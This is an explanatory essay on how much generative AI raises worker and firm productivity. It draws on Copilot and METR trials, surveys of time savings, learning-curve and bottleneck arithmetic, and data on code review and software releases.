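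Use also varied widely between firms. Licence holders used Copilot in 41% of weeks on average, but the average was 6% at one firm and 75% at another. A person's firm predicted their use better than their previous work habits did. All the firms were large and had volunteered to try the product early, so interest alone does not explain the difference.

Collab365's *Study of millions of Copilot Chat sessions* describes a separate Microsoft study that found a larger effect. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions in programs such as Word and Excel rose by 21.2%. But counting clicks and edits doesn't measure output, and these people chose to use AI heavily. The lottery avoids this self-selection.

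The trial is the strongest evidence available, but it is two years old. Participants were new to Copilot, and some in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT, which would make Copilot's measured effect smaller than the effect of AI as a whole. A repeat with current models might find larger savings.

### What workers do with the time

If a typical licence holder saves 1.3 hours in a 40-hour week, that is about 3% of working time. Suh and Oh found a similar figure in their survey of Korean workers. They asked how AI had changed the time workers spent on each task and added up the answers. People who had used AI for work in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time. Across all workers, including those who did not use it, the saving was 1.4%.

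About half of the users saved practically no time, and a small group saved more than 20%. A single task typically accounted for about 70% of a person's time savings. The largest time reductions were for problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%) and developing educational materials (9.8%). Work took longer in 10 of the 156 tasks that Suh and Oh compared, mainly physical coordination and handling customer complaints.

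Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output, with their output before AI set at 100. Surprisingly, the amount of time users saved had almost no correlation (0.008) with the increase in output they reported. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly took the gain as "on-the-job leisure", meaning breaks and idle time during working hours. This would be a sensible choice for a salaried employee with a fixed workload, and people who saved time were more satisfied with their work, even after Suh and Oh accounted for changes in output.

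But the survey can't establish that much. Breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work, about a third of the 3.8% they saved. The two figures have slightly different bases, but much of the saved time must have gone elsewhere, perhaps to other tasks, as most Danish users reported. The answers about output also look unreliable. About 36% of users said they produced less than before they had AI, and two-fifths of these blamed their own inexperience with it. Some may be right, but others probably struggled to express a year of office work as a single number. Random errors in the answers push a correlation towards zero, so the survey could easily miss a real link between saved time and output.

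### Multiplying hours by gain

A simple calculation turns time savings into an estimate for the whole economy. Let h be the share of all working hours in which people use AI, and g the extra output they get from each of those hours. If people spend the time they save on equally productive work, labour productivity rises by

h × g

Narayanan's range in effect assumes a gain (g) of 25%. By mid-2026, American workers were using generative AI in 6.3% of their work hours. With the same gain, productivity would be about 1.6% higher than without AI, nearly twice the top of his range. This is the total effect since the tools appeared. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's launch, it comes to less than half a percentage point a year.

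The same American survey asks workers how much time AI saved them. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series from the St. Louis Fed, puts the saving at 1.6% of all working hours in early 2025 and 2.2% in early 2026. Dividing 2.2% by the 6.3% of working hours spent using AI gives a g of about 34%, or about twenty minutes saved per hour of use. This is approximate because the two percentages come from neighbouring quarters.

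| Share of hours with AI (h) | Gain per hour of use (g) | Rise in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, Narayanan's low figure | 25% | 0.125% |
| 3.5%, Narayanan's high figure | 25% | 0.875% |
| 6.3%, United States in mid-2026 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 6.3% | 34%, from workers' own estimates | 2.2% |
| 6.3% | 12.5%, if the true gain is half as large | 0.8% |

A 25% gain is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from work that suits the tools unusually well. A worker who does the same email in 17% less time gets about 20% more done per hour (1/0.83 ≈ 1.20). With the 31% saving from the first version of the trial, the gain would be 45%. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those using an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%.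 That figure is a gain over a developer's whole output, so the gain during the hours of actual use could be larger.

This affects any projection, because g may fall as h grows. People presumably start with the tasks where AI helps most, so the added hours will include tasks where it helps less. Doubling the hours would then less than double the gain. Better models counteract this by raising g on tasks where people already use AI.

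There is little sign so far that the average user saves more time than in late 2024, although the models have improved greatly since then. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that users in late 2024 reported saving 5.4% of their hours. In 2026, workers as a whole saved 2.2%, and about 39% had used AI for work in the previous week. That is about 5.5% per user, if users work average hours. Total savings have grown because more people use AI. Newcomers may be lowering the average and obscuring some progress, since they probably have less use for AI than the early enthusiasts did.

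### Why workers' own estimates mislead

Workers who report time savings have to estimate how long last week's work would have taken without AI, which nobody measured. Their answers also vary widely. In the November 2024 survey, 20.5% of people who had used AI in the previous week, and 33.5% of daily users, said it had saved them four hours or more, according to ITIF's *Frequent Generative AI Users Report Saving Hours Weekly at Work* (2025).

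Some reported time savings are on work that people would not have done without a chatbot. Suppose an analyst normally sends her manager half a page of notes, which take twenty minutes to write. With a chatbot, she spends an hour producing a five-page memo that she estimates would have taken her four hours without it. She reports saving three hours, but she has spent forty minutes more than she would have spent on the notes. If her manager then needs half an hour to find the two sentences that matter, her estimate leaves out that time too.

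People can also underestimate how much time they save because, as the writer Dror Poleg points out, they may not notice small savings. Saving thirty seconds on each of forty emails adds up to twenty minutes, but few people would think to report it.

A larger sample does not remove these errors. The British government gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants in 12 departments for three months, and staff in all kinds of roles reported saving time, according to Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*. So many participants make the average answer very precise, but each answer is still a guess. Even so, the answers are useful, because people are likely to keep using a tool they believe saves them time.

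### The cost of checking

The gain per hour of use depends heavily on how long it takes to check what the model has written. Say a short report takes an hour to write by hand. Getting a draft from a chatbot takes 15 minutes, and checking and correcting it takes another 15. If every draft is usable, each report takes half the time. But suppose a share q of the drafts turn out to be so poor that the worker has to start again by hand, which she discovers only after checking them. The average report then takes

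30 + 60q minutes

If she discards 30% of the drafts, the average is 48 minutes. She gets 60/48, or 1.25, times as much done per hour, which happens to be the 25% gain in the calculation above. If she discards 50%, the average is an hour and she gains nothing. Above 50%, the chatbot slows her down, though she may well remember the reports she finished with it in half an hour.

Tasks differ in how often the model fails and in how long it takes to check its work. A writer who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph knows what it should mean and can check it in seconds, which may be one reason editing is so common in the Copilot records. She still has to check, because even a small edit can go wrong. One participant in the survey by Brachman and colleagues asked a model only to fix a paragraph's grammar, and the model changed its meaning. Checking a legal analysis or an unfamiliar set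 of accounts can take nearly as long as doing the work, because the person checking has to go back to the same documents.

Interviews and workplace studies show a similar pattern, though most are small. In *Beyond Training* (2025), a series of interviews with Copilot users, nobody complained about its help with writing, and about 70% of the comments on note-taking and summaries were positive. Four of the six comments on making presentations were negative. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), which compares scientists and administrators who used Copilot, cites earlier research in which correcting and checking the output could cancel out the time saved. This was especially true of complex, specialised or creative tasks, which are more common in scientists' work.

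Better models reduce the share of drafts that a worker has to throw away, but she still spends time checking each one. Even with a flawless model, the report in the example would take 30 minutes if she spent 15 of them checking the draft. To save more time, she has to check less, which is safe only if she knows which kinds of mistake the model still makes.

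## How long it takes a worker to learn to use AI well

To use AI well, a worker has to learn which mistakes to look for, which tasks to give the model, how to describe a task and supply the background the model lacks, and when to stop using the model and do the work by hand.

A handler in the claims office who asks a chatbot to write to a customer about a claim gets a bland letter. If she pastes in the policy clause and the adjuster's decision, and mentions that the customer was upset on the phone, she gets a letter she can send after a small change. She learns to check the amounts and dates first, because errors there do the most harm. She also learns that if two corrections haven't fixed a letter, a third probably won't either.

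Little of this can be written in a manual, because it is hard to predict which tasks the model will do reliably. A chatbot that summarises a police report correctly may fail on a repair estimate that looks no harder. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and others on how workers struggle to tell which tasks AI does well.

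Some rules do hold on average. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, which a trainer can explain in a minute. It also reported that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the request. This doesn't prove that a better-written request gets a better answer, since experts also ask about different things.

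Neither rule helps a handler choose between two tasks of the same length. For that she needs a surprising amount of experience. If the model fails on one repair estimate in ten, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that she will see no failures in her first ten estimates, and she needs 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This assumes that she checks every estimate, because she can't learn from a failure she doesn't notice.

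### The learning curve

Researchers often describe improvement through practice with a simple formula:

t(n) = t(1) · n^(−b)

Here t(1) is the time the first attempt takes, t(n) is the time the nth attempt takes, and b sets how quickly the worker improves. Each doubling of n multiplies the time by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts the time by 15%, then 2^(−b) = 0.85 and b is about 0.23. The sixteenth attempt comes after four doublings, so a task that takes 60 minutes at first would then take 60 × 0.85^4, or about 31 minutes. The 15% is assumed rather than measured in office workers using AI.

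| Attempt | Minutes | If the task comes up every working day | Every week | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Week 1 | Week 1 | Month 1 |
| 4 | 43 | Week 1 | Week 4 | Month 4 |
| 8 | 37 | Week 2 | Week 8 | Month 8 |
| 16 | 31 | Week 4 | Week 16 | Month 16 |
| 32 | 27 | Week 7 | Week 32 | Month 32 |

How long a worker takes to learn to use AI well depends heavily on how often the task comes up. Someone who drafts letters with AI every day could be close to her best within two months, while someone who uses it for a monthly report would need more than a year to reach the same point.

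The early attempts can also take more time than they save. If the same task takes 40 minutes by hand, the chatbot is slower for the first five attempts, and the worker loses about 42 minutes in all. From the sixth attempt onwards it is faster, and by the fourteenth she has made up the lost time. A worker who gives up after three attempts has only seen the chatbot slow her down.

Practice can't shorten every part of a task. If the first attempt takes 60 minutes, and 15 of those go on checks that always take the same time, the sixteenth attempt still takes about 38 minutes, which is barely faster than doing the task by hand.

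### When the model changes

The formula assumes that the tool stays the same, but AI tools change often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 three months after Opus 4.5 (Anthropic 2026, *Learning curves*). In three months a worker does a weekly task about 13 times, one fewer than she needs to break even in the example. If she had to start again at 60 minutes with every new model, she would do better to keep doing the task by hand.

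In practice some of the skill carries over, and the new model is usually better. Suppose that a quarter of her practice counts and that a first attempt with the new model takes 45 minutes instead of 60. After sixteen attempts with the old model, she has the equivalent of four with the new one, so the task takes 45 × 0.85^2, or about 33 minutes, slightly longer than the 31 minutes she had reached before. But a colleague who never practised needs 45 minutes, so her old practice saves her about twelve minutes.

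Knowledge of a particular model's weaknesses probably goes out of date first. A claims handler who has learned that the chatbot misreads handwritten repair estimates may keep typing them in for months after a new model can read them accurately. Her abilities to say exactly what she wants and to spot a wrong settlement figure should last longer, because neither depends much on the model.

Practice helps most with tasks that workers repeat many times before the model changes, and with skills that still apply to the next one. Someone who does a task once a month gets only three attempts before the model changes, so it may be sensible for her to wait, or to ask a colleague who has already found out what works.

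### What experienced users of Claude do differently

The same Anthropic report has some of the best data on experienced users. Its sample of a million conversations from one week in February 2026 includes both the Claude chatbot and the service through which companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's economists found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for everyone else.

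Part of the gap arises because these users bring different tasks. When the economists compared conversations about the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap shrank to about 3 points. When they also accounted for the choice of model, the type of use and the user's country, the gap was about 4 points.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, longer-standing users were 8.7 points less likely than newer users to simply give Claude an instruction and more likely to refine the answer over several messages, although Anthropic had suggested a year earlier that they would delegate more. They were also 7 points more likely to use Claude for work. The tasks most typical of them included revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up, while newer users were more likely to ask for haikus and sports scores.

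Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. A transcript can show that the user got a valuation, but not that the valuation was right or that her manager accepted it. Experienced users might also score higher because they keep correcting the answer, so their conversations tend to end without a complaint. This could reflect real skill or just make the transcript look better.

A bigger problem is that the gap could exist even if nobody learned anything. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, half succeed in 70% of their conversations and half in 50%, perhaps because of the kind of work they do, so their average is 60%. Six months later, 45 of the first half but only 15 of the second still use the chatbot, because people who kept failing gave up. If the remaining users all have the same number of conversations, their average is 65%, which is 5 points higher than that of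 a similar group of 100 new users, even though no one has improved.

People who signed up early may also have been more technical. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and describes its results as consistent with learning-by-doing. The Decoder goes further and presents them as evidence that practice makes people better. Comparing users within the same task rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but it can't correct for people who left. To do that, a study would have to follow the same users from their first week, including those who later quit.

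The data can't be used to estimate b in the learning curve either, because they record the days since a person signed up, not how much the person practised. Taken at face value, the gain is modest. In the previous section's short-report example, a failure rate 5 percentage points lower would cut the average time from 48 minutes to 45.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

An experiment can avoid the problem of who chooses to use AI by deciding at random when people use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran such a trial for METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and for nearly every task a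 random draw with even odds determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic models released by early 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were free to use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. If a task would have taken 60 minutes without AI, it took about 71 with it, and the programmer would believe it would have taken 89 without it. Experts who were told about the trial in advance were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

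The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, at about 0.6 both with and without AI. They could tell long tasks from short ones, even though they expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down.

This makes it harder to learn by doing, because people learn from practice only if they can see how it went. A programmer who thinks AI sped him up when it slowed him down has no reason to change how he works. The programmers were also free to work without AI on any task, so one who always knew when it would help should not have been slower on average. However, some said that taking part in the experiment had led them to use AI more than was sensible.

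The trial also gives some idea of where the time went. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. In the screen recordings METR analysed, they spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw everything away and did it himself. Others found that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, such as why an odd-looking line of code had to stay.

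The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers already knew well. AI helped more with unfamiliar ones, and one programmer working with a feature for the first time thought AI had saved him three hours. So these experts may have been using AI mainly where they needed it least. Becker and his colleagues warn against applying the result to small new projects or to code the programmer doesn't know.

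### The dispute about experience

Only 44% of the programmers in the trial had used Cursor before, although 93% had used a language model. In a blog post, Willison (2025) takes the slowdown as a sign that these tools have a steep learning curve, which would mean that the trial measured how beginners perform with them.

Some of the evidence seemed to support him. Programmers did not improve noticeably over their first 50 hours with Cursor, but the only one with more than 50 hours finished his tasks about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, however, a second programmer, whom AI had slowed down, told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including him in the group with more than 50 hours reduces the 25% gain to roughly zero.

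Other results count against the idea that the programmers only needed more time. Those who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out each programmer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. Tasks took about two hours on average, so 50 hours is around 25 tasks. On the 15% learning curve, a task would then take less than half as long as the first, and an improvement of that size should show up even among 16 people. But the curve would apply only to the part of the work that involved AI, so the overall improvement could be smaller, and a smaller one might not show up.

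Becker and his colleagues therefore list lack of skill with the tool as a factor with an unclear effect. They don't rule out large gains after hundreds of hours of use. They also point out that heavy users may get worse at programming without AI, which would make AI look more helpful in a comparison even if their skill with it had not improved.

### What METR has found since

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can edit and test code on their own. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February. For the ten returning programmers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

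Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, although the lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put people off too. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true gain is probably larger.

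The returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, after a 19% slowdown in the first trial. They had better tools as well as more practice, and the trial doesn't show how much each contributed. Comparing them with the new recruits doesn't resolve this, because the intervals for the two groups overlap widely and the recruits were new to the study but not necessarily to AI.

The same data give some sign that programmers can tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI made tasks 6% faster overall, and 12% faster when the programmer had predicted a substantial saving before the coin toss. For the programmer who gained the most, the estimate was 25%. With 57 people, the highest estimate will be partly due to luck, so programmers probably differ less than these estimates suggest.

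In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ, as they did for the analyst with the five-page memo. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, while the median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

People who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains in value, which fits a learning curve, but they may also have been more enthusiastic. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how wrong the first group of programmers were, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. METR was able to examine the work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

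The survey also shows how quickly experience with AI goes out of date. On average, respondents had programmed for 12 years, but had used AI to program for 19 months and agents for only 7, so more than half of their experience with AI was with tools that worked quite differently from agents.

### Training and unequal gains

If practice gives people such poor feedback, training might help, but there is little randomised evidence on it so far. Farach and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, gave 388 employees of a large American retailer the same AI tool and varied only the guidance. In one version, employees worked in pairs and had to follow a set procedure for using AI together. These pairs wrote far fewer documents, and worse ones, than employees who used AI as they liked. In another version, employees received training that presented AI as a "thought partner". The researchers associate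 this training with better documents, but only at the top of the quality range.

The experiment suggests that a bad procedure can be worse than none. It also suggests that a change of attitude is not enough for everyone, perhaps because people must already be good at the task to benefit from discussing it.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found large differences in how much individuals gained from using ChatGPT. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. On average, the ChatGPT group did better on the final exam. But students in that group who were good at writing prompts and at filtering and checking the answers gained much more than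 the rest, while those who were bad at these skills gained little or did worse. Neither their grades nor what they already knew about the subject predicted the gain.

Anand and Idan recommend short courses in these skills, which sounds reasonable, but their experiment did not test one. They gave some of the weaker students an extra hour a day, others permission to study together, and others a list of topics with a suggested order. The list made results more even. The students rated their own skill with AI before the experiment, and they were studying AI, so those who rated themselves highly may have had some other advantage, such as more interest in the topic.

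Becker and his colleagues note that most earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, with AI helping less experienced workers more. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for education. The researchers gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant, and paid them according to their performance. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education gained substantially more, which narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it. The gap was still there when everyone did a follow-up exercise without AI, so the assistant had helped the less educated group do the task but had not made them equally capable.

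The two findings are compatible. Someone who left school early may be good at questioning a chatbot, while a graduate may accept whatever it writes. AI can then reduce differences due to education while creating new ones due to skill with AI. The tests also differed. Cruces and colleagues measured how well people did a task with the assistant at hand, which takes much less skill than using one for three days to study for an exam.

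None of these experiments followed workers for long enough to show how quickly they learn on the job. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* (2026), a trial at a global bank, may come closer. It tests whether training helps staff do better in a job that depends on personal relationships. The trial began in August 2026 and is due to end in June 2027. Until then, employers who pay for AI training have little evidence about whether it works.

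### Whether better models make the skill unnecessary

Better models might make most of this practice unnecessary. Users have less to learn about writing prompts if a model can handle vague requests, and they need to give less background to an agent that can search the company's files. In the learning-curve example, the first attempt took an hour, and practice over sixteen attempts cut that time by 29 minutes. If a new model cut the first attempt to 20 minutes, the same practice would save less than 10 minutes.

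Some AI products already work without prompts from the user. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave a random selection of its customer-service staff an assistant that suggests text while they chat with a customer. Staff didn't have to learn how to ask it for help, but they still had to recognise a good answer when deciding whether to use the text. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that the assistant had no significant effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

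People also tend to use better models for harder work. A handler who trusts the chatbot with letters will eventually try it on a disputed liability case, where she has to explain more and the mistakes are harder to find. The early-2026 models behind Anthropic's data were far better than those of 2023, and experienced users still did better on the same tasks, though for the reasons given above this may not be due to learning. If the gap shrinks with each new model among people who signed up at the same time, that would be good evidence that skill is becoming less important.

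Even then, one part of the skill gets harder to learn as models improve. If the model fails on one claim in ten, a handler who processes ten claims a week needs 29 cases, or about three weeks. If it fails on one in a hundred, she needs 299 cases, or about thirty weeks, and the insurer may change the model twice in that time. She will also probably stop checking after months without an error. The whole office handles 299 claims in a day and a half, so handlers could learn much faster if they all used the chatbot and reported its mistakes to each other.

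## Why faster tasks do not always make a faster organisation

In the claims office, handlers prepared a third more claims, but the office closed only 5% more because the senior adjusters couldn't approve payments any faster. The same can happen wherever AI speeds up one step but not the others.

### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Let p be the share of a process's time that AI affects, and let s be how many times faster that part becomes. If the whole process used to take one unit of time, the unaffected part still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s. The overall speed-up is

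1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up one step of a process saves time only on that step, so the other steps limit the overall gain. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to deliver software, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and releasing it. If coding becomes three times faster, delivery takes 80% of the old time (0.7 + 0.1), which makes it 1.25 times faster. If coding took no time at all, delivery would still be only 1.43 times faster.

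| Share of time affected (p) | Twice as fast | Three times as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 2.50 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

With p at 30%, a tool that triples coding speed delivers more than half of the possible gain. After that, using AI for testing and review helps more than a faster coding tool. Amodei's remark that people might get ten times as much done once AI automates 90% of a job corresponds to the bottom right-hand cell of the table.

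The formula overstates the speed-up if the other steps get slower, or if people can't spend the time they save on those steps. If the new code is harder to review and test, so that the remaining 70% of the work takes 20% longer, the speed-up falls from 1.25 to 1.06. If it takes 29% longer, there is no gain. The claims handlers can't use their saved time on the remaining steps because they have no authority to approve payments.

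Delays can become long even when a reviewer has enough time to handle all the work. For example, a manager who needs 48 minutes on average to approve a document can get through 50 in a 40-hour week. If 40 arrive each week, the standard formula for a simple queue gives an average wait of about three working hours before she starts on one. If her staff use AI to write a fifth more, or 48 a week, the wait rises to about nineteen hours. At 60 a week, her backlog grows by ten documents every week. These figures assume that documents arrive at random and that review times vary a good deal, but in most queues delays rise steeply as the workload approaches the reviewer's limit.

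### The weak-link argument

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to whole economies, describing production as a set of tasks that all have to succeed. A firm that fails at sourcing, quality control or delivery can waste good work everywhere else, much as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Jones also uses the argument to explain why radiologists still have jobs. There are more of them today, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training them. Jones points out that radiologists do more than read scans, and the rest of a job can become more valuable when a machine takes over part of it.

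How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. More code can largely make up for a lack of reviewers only if the elasticity is above 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets it well below 1, so even with unlimited output of most tasks, the scarcest one still limits total output. At an elasticity of exactly 0.5, the standard formula for combining two inputs becomes the bottleneck formula above, with p as the weight of the input that AI affects. At 0.25 the limit is tighter, and tripling an input with a weight of 30% raises total output by 12%, compared with 25% at 0.5.

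Jones and Tonetti use this model to simulate the future of the American economy. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Both dates are rough, since the paper is a preliminary draft and the economists used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which tasks each industry had automated, which they call a "heroic measurement".

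The argument stops applying when AI takes over the remaining steps too. If AI can do 90% of a process instantly, the process is ten times faster, and if it can also do the last 10%, the formula sets no limit. People who accept this arithmetic can therefore still disagree strongly about growth if they expect the last steps to be automated at different times. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post about Jones's work, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because it projects earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links.

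A firm can also remove a slow step without automating it, as the insurer would by changing its signature rule. Redesigning a whole firm takes longer than changing one rule.

### A company that set out to double its output

Software is the best place to test this, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record almost every step of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured progress in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the shared code.

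The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. Very little changed when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used an AI tool, then climbed to about 1.5 times its original level after three months and twice its original level after nine.

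It is uncertain how much of this gain AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. When He and colleagues compared developers with others in the same month, the estimated gain fell to 1.46 times. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. That is reasonable, but the range of estimates is still wide.

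Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61 and they were active on only about one more day a month. Longer code isn't necessarily more useful, though, and AI tools can write more than necessary. After adopting AI, developers produced 44% more in the company's projects begun since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers on mature projects.

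The company was an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on developers' AI spending. Their average spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

The difficulty was code review. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

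| Share of pull requests | Before | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The total had tripled, so even at 21% of it, commented reviews rose to about 1.7 times their earlier number. The number of reviewers grew by a similar proportion, and the median reviewer still wrote about three such reviews a month. People approved more code without comment, and by these figures the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

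The remaining human reviews took longer. After the mandate, pull requests labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others of similar size by the same developer. Among merged pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company's overall delays came back down in early 2026, but mainly because more code skipped human review.

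He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as essentially flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when reviewers approve code without comment, and a fault may go unnoticed for months before anyone undoes the change. Developers also fixed 2.6 times as many bugs, a larger increase than for pull requests as a whole, and the data don't show whether those bugs were old or new.

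So the company got around its bottleneck largely by skipping human review. This is an easy way to produce more if those reviews seldom caught anything important, but otherwise the company will have to deal later with some of the problems they would have caught.

### From code to software that people use

After a pull request is merged, more work remains before customers can use the product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work beyond the merge in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

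They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types; agents that edit code under supervision; and agents that work on their own. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of related changes), rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with autocomplete and supervised agents, and 180% with all three. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

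The bottleneck formula gives a rough idea of what this implies. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, then coding would account for about 36% of the work of producing a release. Demirer and colleagues use a more detailed model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort that has not changed. If output at one stage is multiplied by A, output at the next is multiplied by

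(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The economists fitted θ and σ to the results for autocomplete, which helps directly only with writing lines of code. The best fit was a θ of 0.75 and a σ of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. The right-hand column below comes from applying the formula five times, starting from the measured rise in lines of code.

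| Stage, autocomplete only | Measured rise | Rise from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | starting point |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The model fits the five measurements decently, but that should be expected with two adjustable numbers, and Demirer and colleagues treat the fit only as suggestive. With the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files changed by at most 59%.

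Supervised agents raised the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the model predicts from their effect on lines of code alone, probably because they help with those stages directly. Agents that work on their own can open a pull request without a programmer. The bottleneck is therefore moving closer to the release as the tools improve, and the gap between coding and releases may narrow.

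More releases have not yet led to more use. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. But each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than those of earlier months had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

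The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have time for more apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Downloads also don't fully measure what AI has added, because they leave out software that companies write for their own use or sell to other businesses. The company that He and colleagues studied sells software to other businesses. Its records don't show how much more its customers received, but in the GitHub data, 2.5 times as many pull requests came with only 1.3 times as many releases.

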